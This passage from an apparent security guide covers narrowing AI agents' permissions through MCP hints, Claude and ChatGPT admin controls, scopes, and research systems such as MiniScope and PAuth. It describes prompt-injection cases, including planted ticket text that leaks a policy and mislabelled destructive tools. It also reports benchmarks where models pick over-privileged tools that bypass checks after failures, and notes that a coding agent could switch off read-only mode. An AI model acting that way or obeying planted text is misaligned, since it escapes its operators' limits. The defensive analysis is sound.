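A client can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It might run a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` immediately but ask before running one with `destructiveHint: true`. However, the server's developer writes the labels, and the protocol doesn't check that they match what the tool does. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A client that relied on the label would skip the confirmation, leaving the user worse off than if the tool had no label.

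When MCP's designers added the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

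`openWorldHint` also doesn't distinguish tools that bring in outsiders' text from tools that send data to outsiders, and someone applying the lethal trifecta needs to assess those two risks separately. Reading the ticket desk only brings in outsiders' text, `send_mail` mostly sends data out, and web fetch does both. All three tools could reasonably have `openWorldHint: true`, so even when developers label them honestly and carefully, a client can't tell from the hint which ones an attacker could use to receive a stolen contract.

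The meaning of "outside" also depends on where the server runs. A developer might set the hint to false for `search_mail` because the tool contacts only the company's mail server, even though strangers wrote many of the messages there. The maintainers advise treating content from anything classed as external as possibly untrusted, but that wouldn't help here because the developer has classed the mail server as internal. Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity.

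Anthropic requires labels on every tool in Claude's connector directory and attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels. Its review criteria also require developers to put reads and writes in separate tools, so that an administrator can block one without the other. But by default, a new connector gets only an automatic scan before Anthropic lists it. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for "Verified" status, so a mistaken read-only label could get through.

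Clients can also ask for confirmation when it isn't needed. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, two developers report that ChatGPT showed a "write" badge on tools they had labelled read-only and asked for confirmation on every call. This is safer than skipping a necessary confirmation, but one developer found it tedious, and people who find prompts tedious may stop reading them.

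### Tool settings in Claude

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set each tool, or a whole category such as write and delete tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic says individual users can't override these settings. A company could, for example, let its support assistant search mail but not send it.

Enterprise plans can add limits for particular groups of employees through custom roles. If an employee has several roles, the most permissive one counts, but it can't exceed the organisation's own setting. Ranking the settings as Blocked = 0, Needs approval = 1 and Always allow = 2, the limit for a tool is

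min(P, max(r₁, …, rₖ)),

where P is the organisation's setting and r₁ to rₖ are the settings in the employee's k roles. Suppose the organisation sets `send_mail` to "Needs approval". One of an employee's roles blocks the tool, and another always allows it. The result is min(1, max(0, 2)) = 1, so the employee can have Claude send mail after approving each message, despite the role that blocks it. To prevent this, the company has to block the tool for the whole organisation or in every role the employee holds. Employees can choose a stricter setting for themselves but not a looser one.

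Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* gives the example of a role that can search Jira but do nothing else there. If someone with that role asks for a new ticket, Claude replies that it has no tool for the task. Hiding a tool this way is not enough if the tool still works when called, as Millstone and colleagues warn, so Anthropic's servers also reject calls to blocked tools. This covers Claude's web, desktop and mobile applications and the coding agent Claude Code. If the permissions fail to load, the servers deny access.

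These role limits don't cover connectors that an employee runs on their own machine. They also don't apply to employees with a built-in role, such as User or Admin, who get only the organisation's settings. An administrator who tests the limits from an Admin account may therefore see different behaviour than employees do.

A write tool set to "Needs approval" still works once someone approves the call, so the setting isn't read-only. In *Claude*, a short guide to setting up read-only connectors, Hartherz warns that Claude's Auto Mode treats "Needs approval" as permission to proceed. As an extra safeguard, Claude Cowork requires employees to approve write tools for each task unless the organisation turns on a separate setting.

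### Action settings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has separate controls for which actions an app may take and when ChatGPT must ask first. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can enable an app's read actions, its write actions, or selected actions. They also choose whether ChatGPT enables all actions the app's developer adds later, only the read actions, or none.

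A separate permission sets when ChatGPT asks the user. The options range from asking before every action, including reads, to letting an individual app do anything without asking. In between, ChatGPT can read freely and ask before changes, or ask only about actions it doesn't consider low-risk. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) stated in June that external writes require confirmation, but according to the newer help pages, some do not. An administrator who relied on the whitepaper could wrongly expect a prompt before every write.

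Some apps have no action settings, so an administrator can only turn the whole app on or off. The app permissions apply only to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For Workspace Agents, which employees build for particular jobs, the builder chooses which actions are available and when the agent must ask before acting. Codex has its own controls, and the whitepaper says that limits on custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly apply to it.

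A company can also connect its own MCP server. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the server no longer has to offer `search` and `fetch`, the two tools Rehberger had to provide, but deep research still uses only the server's read actions. For ordinary chats, an administrator approves a "frozen" copy of the server's list of tools and their inputs. If the developer adds a tool, ChatGPT can't use it until an administrator refreshes the list and enables the tool.

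### GitHub's read-only mode

A setting in Claude or ChatGPT limits only what the agent does through that product. A server flag applies closer to the service, in the program that provides the tools.

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only flag. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* shows the code behind it, which removes every tool that GitHub hasn't labelled `readOnlyHint: true`, including tools with no label. The label is more trustworthy here than one from an unknown party's server because GitHub writes both the label and the code that applies it.

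According to the MCP maintainers, about 17% of users enable read-only mode. Some of the other 83% may still prevent writes by connecting with read-only tokens, but the figure suggests that most people keep a server's default tools. Supabase's users also had to turn on read-only mode themselves.

Read-only mode is also easy to turn off. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* lists four ways to turn it on. The server that GitHub hosts accepts a request header or a special web address, and a local copy accepts a command-line flag or an environment variable. Whoever controls this configuration can remove the setting, which may include a coding agent if it can edit the file where its connectors are listed. The write tools will then work again if the token still permits writing.

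GitHub (2025) lets users set a narrower limit by naming the tools they want. Someone who only reads files and pull requests can load two tools instead of the 27 in the groups that contain them.

Either limit depends on the server applying it correctly. One user reported that version 0.31.0 ignored the read-only flag in a new HTTP mode. The server still offered tools for creating branches and merging pull requests, and they worked.

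### Reads that change something

It isn't always obvious whether a tool only reads. Web services distinguish requests by method, and a browser normally sends a GET request to load a page and a POST to submit a form. Anthropic's review criteria class GET as a safe method and POST as unsafe. But each site's developer decides what a GET request does there, as the Google Form in the Superhuman attack showed. An agent whose only web tool sends GET requests could still cancel a subscription or confirm an appointment on a site where opening a link does so.

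Reading can also affect the machine the agent runs on. PromptArmor notes that a mail connector may download attachments for the model to read. An attachment from an attacker could contain malware or exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, even if the connector changes nothing in the mailbox.

Reads and writes are even harder to tell apart with databases, because one tool often accepts any query the model writes. The server has to either work out whether each query will change anything or run it where changes are impossible, and several servers have got this wrong.

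Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines the example server that Anthropic published for PostgreSQL, a database system. The server started a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses every change, before each query and cancelled it afterwards. But the server accepted several commands in one query, and one of them could close the transaction. PostgreSQL then ran the remaining commands with all the permissions of the account the server used. Datadog's researchers deleted every table in a test database this way. In their example, an ordinary chatbot user asked for the query, so the attack didn't require access to the server.

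A security researcher first reported the flaw eight days after Anthropic released the server in November 2024. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but didn't release a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week.

Connecting the server through a read-only database account would have protected the tables. Datadog recommends this, but found that an attacker could still close the transaction and change the connection's settings for all users sharing it. Setting a time limit of one millisecond, for example, would make nearly every later query fail until the server replaced the connection. A corrected version of the server from Zed Industries accepts only one command per query and discards the connection after each use.

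Other database servers tried to recognise harmful queries from their text. One server, listed as vulnerable in OSV, a public database of software flaws, checked whether a query began with SELECT, the usual command for reading data. A harmful command could come later in the same query. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used a list of forbidden inputs in its PostgreSQL server. According to Rapid7, the list was incomplete, so an attacker could plant text that changed data despite the read-only limit. A related flaw let planted text run commands on the computer hosting the database, even when the server was in its default read-only mode. AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7.

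The more serious flaw could be exploited only if the database account had unusually broad powers, such as those of a "superuser". AWS says the strongest protection is a dedicated account with minimal privileges, because the database will then refuse a forbidden command even if the server lets it through. The database has to determine what a command does to run it, so it can block writes more reliably than a filter that infers the command's effect from its text. Supabase's read-only setting applies the same principle by running queries as a read-only database user.

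### The token and the account

The connected service enforces the token's scopes and the account's role, so these limits hold even when the model, the client and the connector all fail.

Many companies never get this protection, because they approve broad access first and restrict the agent later. In Hartherz's instructions, for example, the user connects the service with full permissions, then blocks the write and delete tools in Claude. Anthropic tells administrators that blocking those tools "holds it read-only". That is true of what Claude can do through the connector, but the token still permits writes. Anyone who stole the token, or any other program with access to it, could use it to make changes without going through Claude.

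OpenAI also treats the provider's permissions as a separate check, so turning off write actions in ChatGPT leaves those permissions in place. With Microsoft's services, an administrator can limit the permissions themselves by turning off unwanted actions before ChatGPT requests access. ChatGPT then doesn't request the permissions those actions need, unless another enabled Microsoft app needs them.

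An account's role can also limit what an agent does. Microsoft (2026) describes a database connector that offers each role only the operations that role may perform, and limits which fields it can see. But an assistant often uses an employee's own account, and support staff need to send mail themselves. The company can't remove the account's permission to send mail just to restrict the agent, so it needs either a separate account for the agent or a token with fewer permissions than the employee has.

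A separate account can expose data if several people share it. In Claude, a custom connector with a shared credential can reach everything that credential can, including data the employee using it couldn't otherwise access. If a shared account can read every file, a new employee could use it to read the directors' contracts, even though the account is read-only.

### Network limits

The MCP maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to use network controls or a sandbox, not a label. These controls matter most for agents that can run commands on a computer, because such agents don't have to use a connector. If the computer holds a password or token for the document store, the agent can contact the store directly, even if a client setting hides the connector's write tools. A sandbox that blocks the store's address would stop the request, whatever program sent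 it.

A network limit applies only to traffic that passes through it. Claude contacts custom connectors from Anthropic's cloud, not from the employee's computer, so those requests don't pass through the company's office firewall. If the company runs the MCP server itself, it can restrict incoming connections to Anthropic's addresses. This blocks connections from other addresses, but it lets through Claude's harmful calls as well as its harmless ones.

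A product setting that sounds like a network limit may not be one. OpenAI's whitepaper described ChatGPT's "Manage domains" setting as restricting outside calls to approved domains, but the current help page describes it as restricting which email domains an employee's connected account may use. That would stop an employee from connecting a personal mailbox, but it wouldn't stop ChatGPT from sending a contract to a stranger from a company mailbox. For some tools, OpenAI also lets enterprise administrators restrict recipients.

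OpenAI's Lockdown Mode comes closer to a network limit, though the leak through HTML previews got past it.

### Connectors that change after approval

Even a well-chosen limit may not last, because developers keep changing their connectors. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the ChatGPT and Claude directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed. Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Some of the rewrites may have been trivial, and most of the changes did not turn a reading tool into a writing one.

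The most relevant changes were rarer. Twenty-one connectors went from fully read-only to having write tools, and 12 existing tools changed category from read-only to write-capable. The behaviour of those 12 tools may not have changed. If a developer was correcting a wrong label, the tool could already write, and administrators had approved it based on false information.

Dropbox's connector changed more than most, growing from 8 tools to 24 and from 3 write tools to 10. The number of tools labeled "destructive" rose from zero to four. The connector also began requesting eight permission scopes and adding instructions to the model's context. An administrator who reviewed it in mid-May would have approved less than half of what it offered six weeks later.

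The two directories grew at very different speeds:

| | ChatGPT, May to end of June | Claude, May to end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 1,014 to 1,933 | 428 to 535 |
| Tools | 7,148 to 20,214 | 5,905 to 7,750 |
| Connectors with a write tool | 38% to 46% | 54% to 55% |
| Share of tools that write | 27.6% to 31.5% | 28.0% to 27.3% |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 16 | 5 |

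Roughly 2% of the read-only connectors in each directory gained a write tool. ChatGPT's directory looks much less stable in the last row of the table because it had far more read-only connectors. Applying the table's percentages to the number of connectors gives about 630 to 1,040 for ChatGPT and 200 to 240 for Claude. If each connector had an independent 2% chance, a company with 20 read-only connectors would have about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%) that at least one would gain a write tool within six weeks.

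PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for such changes, and its figure of one change every nine minutes counts small edits along with serious ones. The directories were also growing unusually fast, so the rate may not hold. On the other hand, they contained only 1,442 connectors in early May, so PromptArmor had less than six weeks to observe many of the 2,517.

If the company had approved Dropbox in May and blocked its three write tools by name, the block would not have covered the seven added later. In ChatGPT, the setting for new actions determines whether the assistant gets them. "Only enable new read actions" excludes them if they are labeled correctly, and "Disable new actions" excludes them regardless of label. In Claude, a role's baseline setting covers connectors that the company adds later, but an administrator who has set a connector's tools one by one should check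 what setting a new tool receives.

The frozen list for custom servers in ChatGPT is stricter, because an administrator has to approve each new tool and sees a comparison when an existing one changes. But OpenAI freezes only the tool's definition. The code that runs the tool stays on the developer's server, so the developer could make `search_files` delete files without changing its name or inputs. A server's read-only flag has the same weakness if the same developer runs the server and writes the faulty code. GitHub's flag would at least remove a new write tool that was labeled correctly, and a list of named tools would exclude it whatever its label.

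If a token is limited to reading, the service refuses writes even after the developer adds or rewrites tools, until someone approves more permissions. PromptArmor counted 86 new permission requests during the study, and Supermetrics, a marketing data connector, went from requesting read access to requesting write access. A user who approves such a request removes the protection. If a token already had full permissions, new write tools could use it immediately. A read-only account stays read-only even if the user approves a broader token, because the token can't give the account rights it lacks.

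Fifty connectors began using new addresses during the study. A network limit that permits only listed addresses would block them until someone updated the list, but it would not block new write tools at an address already on the list.

Some changes affect how the model uses its tools without altering the tools or their permissions. By the end of June, 283 connectors were using a new ChatGPT feature to add their own instructions to the model's context. Aleph, for example, uses it to instruct the model to call a feedback tool when another tool gives a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. A company that restricts writing to its own files would still be exposed to this risk unless it also blocked the feedback tool.

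Organisations that review a connector only once can miss all of this. Dartmouth College lets staff install an approved connector without another review "unless the app's scope changes". If reviewers take "scope" to mean the token's permissions, the rule would require a new review when Supermetrics requested write access, but not when a connector added a tool for deleting files that its token could already delete.

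## Choosing the smallest sufficient permission

A read-only account suits an agent that only looks things up. The support assistant has to post replies, so it needs at least one write tool, but it doesn't need to delete files or open staff contracts. The usual rule is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires.

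Choosing the smallest sufficient permission is easy for a program that prints payslips, because it does the same job every month and an administrator can list what it needs. An agent gets its tasks after setup, from a user who describes them in ordinary language and may want something different each time. It may also discover extra steps partway through a task. Companies therefore tend to grant access for a role instead of a task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) describes agents that receive fixed credentials at setup and hold every tool the role might need during every task.

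Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use GitHub's MCP server as an example. One common kind of token gives an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, for every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools for that repository. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the Pacman leak. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository.

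Their proposal is to give the agent a small baseline of access and let it borrow more for a limited time, at a price, from a budget that refills. The price rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change things. If φ is the share of those three that the session has already had, the price is multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 after the agent acquires one of the three and 3 after it acquires two, and it can't acquire the third. Giving a permission back doesn't lower φ, because what the agent read is still in its context. Nobody has tested the scheme yet. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa concede that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget, though a person might.

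### Five levels of access

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer a customer whom the company charged twice in March. The company could narrow the assistant's access at any of five levels.

| Level | What it limits | Smallest sufficient access for this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can choose from | Read a ticket, search mail, reply to a ticket |
| Current call | Which tool it may call at this step | Reply only after finding the invoices |
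| Arguments | The values in the call | Reply only on this ticket |
| Returned data | How much a read brings back | This customer's March invoices, not the whole mailbox |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | Search for the invoices, with no right to reply |

Narrowing one level doesn't narrow the others. An assistant that can write only ticket replies can still post the wrong document, and one that can reply only on the right ticket can still read more than it needs before replying. The fourth row matters most for an agent that is otherwise read-only, because data it never fetched can't leak through a web address or an image.

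*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent gets but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that this check should happen at the moment of each call. The user who made the request, the model that chose the action and the program that holds the credentials may all be separate, and a system can compare what each is entitled to do only when the call is made.

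Delegation raises a further problem, because the agent that assigns a subtask usually also decides how much access to grant for it. The coding system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a limit on access for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. Sub-agents can derive their access only from that limit, so text planted in a repository can't raise it.

### A scope is wider than a task

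OAuth, the standard behind most connectors' tokens, mostly grants permission for a type of action, such as sending mail, rather than for sending a specific message to a specific person. If a user tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, which also includes the amount and the recipient.

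Narrower scopes reduce excess access but don't eliminate it. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but an agent with that scope could still send $499 to a stranger. Defining a separate scope for every amount and recipient would create too many to manage. Some values also aren't known when the user grants access. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the agent has to look up the balance first. An OAuth extension lets a permission specify exact values, but the user then has to approve each call as its values become known.

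MiniScope, a research system, finds the smallest set of scopes a plan needs from those that services already offer. PAuth, another research system, replaces scopes with a check against the user's stated task.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and the connected services. The program starts with no permissions and uses each service's public documentation to list the methods, or individual operations, that each scope allows. The program ranks scope B as broader than scope A if B allows everything A does and more.

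Scope names are a poor guide to this ranking. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but allows fewer methods. Several unrelated scopes may also allow the same method, as they do for 24 of Calendar's 37 methods, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total permission.

When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then chooses scopes to

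minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

where xᵥ is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v allows. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan. Suppose the plan is to search a mailbox and send one message. If a reading scope allows 6 methods, a sending scope allows 2 and a full-access scope allows 79, the first two cost 8 together, so MiniScope asks for that pair.

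The user can refuse the scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. The agent never holds the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the credentials only if the call passes, so an agent can't submit a harmless plan and then do something that needs a broader scope.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, agreed with MiniScope 70–83% of the time, and two open models agreed 20–34% of the time. The comparison could not reveal mistakes by MiniScope, because its own answers counted as correct. The models' mistakes still matter, because the commercial models usually asked for too much access. For plans that spanned several services, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose scopes that allowed,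 on average, 1.47 times as many methods as MiniScope's did. MiniScope's checks added only 1–6% to the running time.

A 2025 test of connectors in ChatGPT and Claude found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones that modify and delete mail. Scopes covering 32 methods would have been enough. Both products have since changed their connectors, but the finding still shows why an administrator should compare the permissions on a consent screen with the tools the connector offers.

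An example from Zhu and colleagues shows MiniScope's weakness. A user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email tells the agent to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask for full access to the mailbox, and the user can notice that something is wrong. But the user asked for a reply and expects a permission request at about this point, so someone in a hurry might approve it.

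An attack that stays within a granted scope doesn't trigger a permission request. Once the user has allowed sending, planted text can change the recipient or the message, and MiniScope will forward the call. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting permissions to particular recipients as an extension. They left this out because more precise permissions would require asking the user more questions. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, users already had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

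### PAuth

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, treats the user's request as the permission. For example, a user might write, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

The user signs this text, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The model is given only the task and the list of available tools, so an attacker can't influence it by planting text on a web page. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that concerns the bank's own tools. Chase's resulting rule is to expect one transfer, from the user to Citi, of a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance exceeds $1,000.

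The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in what Sharma and colleagues call an envelope, a signed record of the value and how Citi produced it. The agent then asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000 and that a quarter of it is $300, and makes the payment. If planted text had led the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase would have asked the user about that exact transfer.

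Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing a value, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. It let all 100 tasks finish without asking the user anything, but only after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. With the original wording, 71 passed. The other 29 left out a detail or told the agent to look it up, for example in a file.

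Those 29 are a better guide to office work than the perfect score. PAuth can predict a value that software can calculate, but not one that a language model generates, such as the text of a ticket reply. It marks such values as unpredictable, and no actual value matches that mark. An employee who tells the support assistant to work through the morning's tickets would therefore have to approve every reply, or at least confirm a rewritten task that included its wording.

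An envelope proves where a value came from, but it doesn't prove that the person who wrote the value was honest. If the task is to refund a customer to the account number in her ticket, the ticketing system can validly sign a number that a stranger typed there. PAuth would accept that number because the user's request referred to the one in the ticket. Preventing this requires a rule about who may supply an account number, which is closer to the rules that track data as it moves between tools.

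PAuth also requires each service to have a language model that translates tasks correctly, and each service sees the full text of the task, including parts that concern other companies. In the tests, translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and every server involved has to do its own. These requirements seem reasonable for bank transfers, which involve few values and where a mistake is expensive. For answering tickets, PAuth would mostly reproduce the approval prompts it was meant to replace.

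### When no grant is the smallest

MiniScope's calculation always produces an answer, but the answer depends on its use of method counts. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) asked how often a single smallest grant exists.

A grant F is a set of scopes. Let A(F) be the operations that F allows and T the operations that a task requires. F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), and it is a minimal sufficient grant if no other sufficient grant allows only a proper subset of A(F). A task can have several minimal sufficient grants, each allowing something that the others don't.

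Xu looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and related services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique minimum, depending on the type of access. For Google, it was 3.2% of tasks built from the methods for one kind of resource. Much of the difference is probably because Google divides its scopes more finely within each service.

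One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a data warehouse. Two grants are minimal:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286, including BigQuery's write surface | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

Neither is simply smaller. The first covers about half as many methods but lets the agent change data in BigQuery. The second is Google's read-only option but opens far more of the company's cloud to the agent. (Xu infers which methods change something mainly from the type of web request, so the 61 may include some that only read.)

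A company that always picks the option labeled "read-only" would choose the second. That makes sense if its main worry is damage, or if the agent has no way to send data out. If the agent can also fetch live web pages, the second option's wider access gives an attacker more to steal. The first may then be safer, especially if the company can restore its BigQuery data from a backup. The better choice depends on the agent's other tools, which a permission table doesn't list.

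Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't show which of two sufficient permissions is smaller. In the two main types of access, 67.4% and 74.4% of the competing pairs had equal ratings. For example, two permissions rated 4 each allow listing and creating certain access grants, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other reaches 11.

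Xu also had six frontier models choose from lists of sufficient grants. When the lists mixed minimal grants with larger ones, the models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1% of the decisions, however, another option on the list was at least as small on every measure Xu used and smaller on at least one. In a separate test with only minimal grants, models that saw just the permissions' names chose the grant that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. Telling them how many operations each grant allowed raised this to 79.9%. People approving a grant would probably benefit from seeing this count too, and Xu recommends showing them the alternatives.

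Asking for access one step at a time, as MCP recommends, rarely led to a larger grant than necessary. In 23,448 simulated Google workflows, choosing the narrowest option at each step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often a working agent faces such a choice. An agent that mostly reads calendars might never have to make one. But the BigQuery conflict doesn't depend on how Xu generated the tasks, and anyone who has to approve that task will face it.

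### Which tool the agent picks

An agent with several permitted tools can still use a stronger one than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios published in June. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records, and any of six tools can do it. Three ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while three more powerful ones bypass those checks, for example by writing directly to the database.

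The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates don't describe the best agents now available.

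Agents chose unnecessarily powerful tools mostly after an ordinary tool had failed. These failures were temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. A person briefly locked out of a personnel system might also be tempted to use the database password, but would be more likely to understand why they shouldn't.

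*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports an October rerun of the scenarios on eight models. Two small Qwen models used an over-privileged tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, and in 56.6% and 63.4% when ordinary tools failed. The benchmark makes every ordinary tool fail on its first call, so the higher figures reflect worse conditions than average. These figures can also vary a lot between setups. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

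A low over-privilege rate doesn't always mean that the agent finished the job properly. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was over-privileged in 1.5% of scenarios but completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, although a second try would have worked. For a company worried about its database, stopping is safer than switching to a tool with more access.

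Labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced over-privileged use by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, the agents mainly tried all the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, and to retry before moving up, worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3%.

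Training can also help if it targets this behaviour. Yang, Bu and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27.0% by rewarding it for staying with ordinary tools. General safety training made another Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The surest remedy is still to withhold the powerful tools, since an agent can't fall back on a tool it doesn't have.

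### Removing tools before and during a task

Researchers have tested limiting an agent's tools as a defense against attacks since *AgentDojo* (2024), which included 70 tools, 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals. Its tool filter chooses the tools before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so text planted there can't influence the choice.

The filter did well against AgentDojo's other built-in defences. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* recalculated the results for an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

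| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text | 40.2% | Not given |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Detecting injections with a classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Filtering the tools | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Without a defence, the agent completed 67.1% of the ordinary tasks. The classifier stopped nearly as many attacks as the filter but made the agent much less useful.

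*VeriGrey* (2026) added a tool filter to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and attacked the agent with prompts that a program had refined through repeated testing. The filter prevented many attacks, and the agent still produced a code change every time. But the refined prompts still achieved five of the attacker's goals, compared with three for simpler prompts. *VeriGrey* calls filtering a partial fix, which seems right, because a coding agent needs powerful tools for its ordinary work.

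A filter that runs once must keep every tool the task will need at any point. If the assistant has to send an email at the end, it also has the sending tool while it reads a stranger's message at the start. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead choose the visible tools again before each step. Their system works out which tool the task needs next. If that tool is risky, it stays hidden until certain facts have been established:

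visible tools = {t in the next step : t is low-risk, or αₜ ⊆ s},

where αₜ is the set of facts that tool t requires and s is the set of facts established so far. For a task to answer Dana's email about the budget, the agent first sees only the tools for finding and reading the message. The sending tool appears once the system has confirmed the recipient. If the user asked only for a summary, it never appears.

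Iyer and Babu tested several ways of choosing tools from a set of 100. Their simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool.

| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 100% |
| Those with all their inputs available | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 25% |
| Those needed for the next step, with risky ones hidden until authorised | 0% |

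They then repeated the last two conditions with seven real models, which all had the same results, 25% and 0%. This suggests that the test measured the filter rather than the models' judgement, since the agent often had only one tool to choose from. That suits the purpose, because the defence shouldn't depend on the model resisting an attack. However, the surrounding software must refuse calls to hidden tools. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the operating system's kernel enforces this by giving the agent channels only to the functions its task needs.

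The zero result also depends on who can establish the facts. Iyer and Babu tested the case where a planted sentence can mark a recipient as confirmed, and found that the sending tool becomes visible and the protection fails. Their system also does not check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible.

For the support assistant, this does little to prevent the original ticket attack. The stranger asks the assistant to include the discount policy in its reply to their ticket. A filter can't remove the reply tool because the assistant needs it to do its job, and it can't block the recipient because the stranger should receive a reply, just not one containing that policy. The company could restrict what the assistant can read. If the assistant answers public tickets through an account that can open the refund policy but not the discount policy, it can't quote the discount policy to anyone.

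## Allowing writes under conditions

The support assistant needs a tool for posting replies to do its job, but that tool alone is enough for the stranger in the ticket attack to receive the discount policy. The company can keep the tool and set conditions for using it. The simplest condition is that an employee approves each reply.

### What an approval prompt has to show

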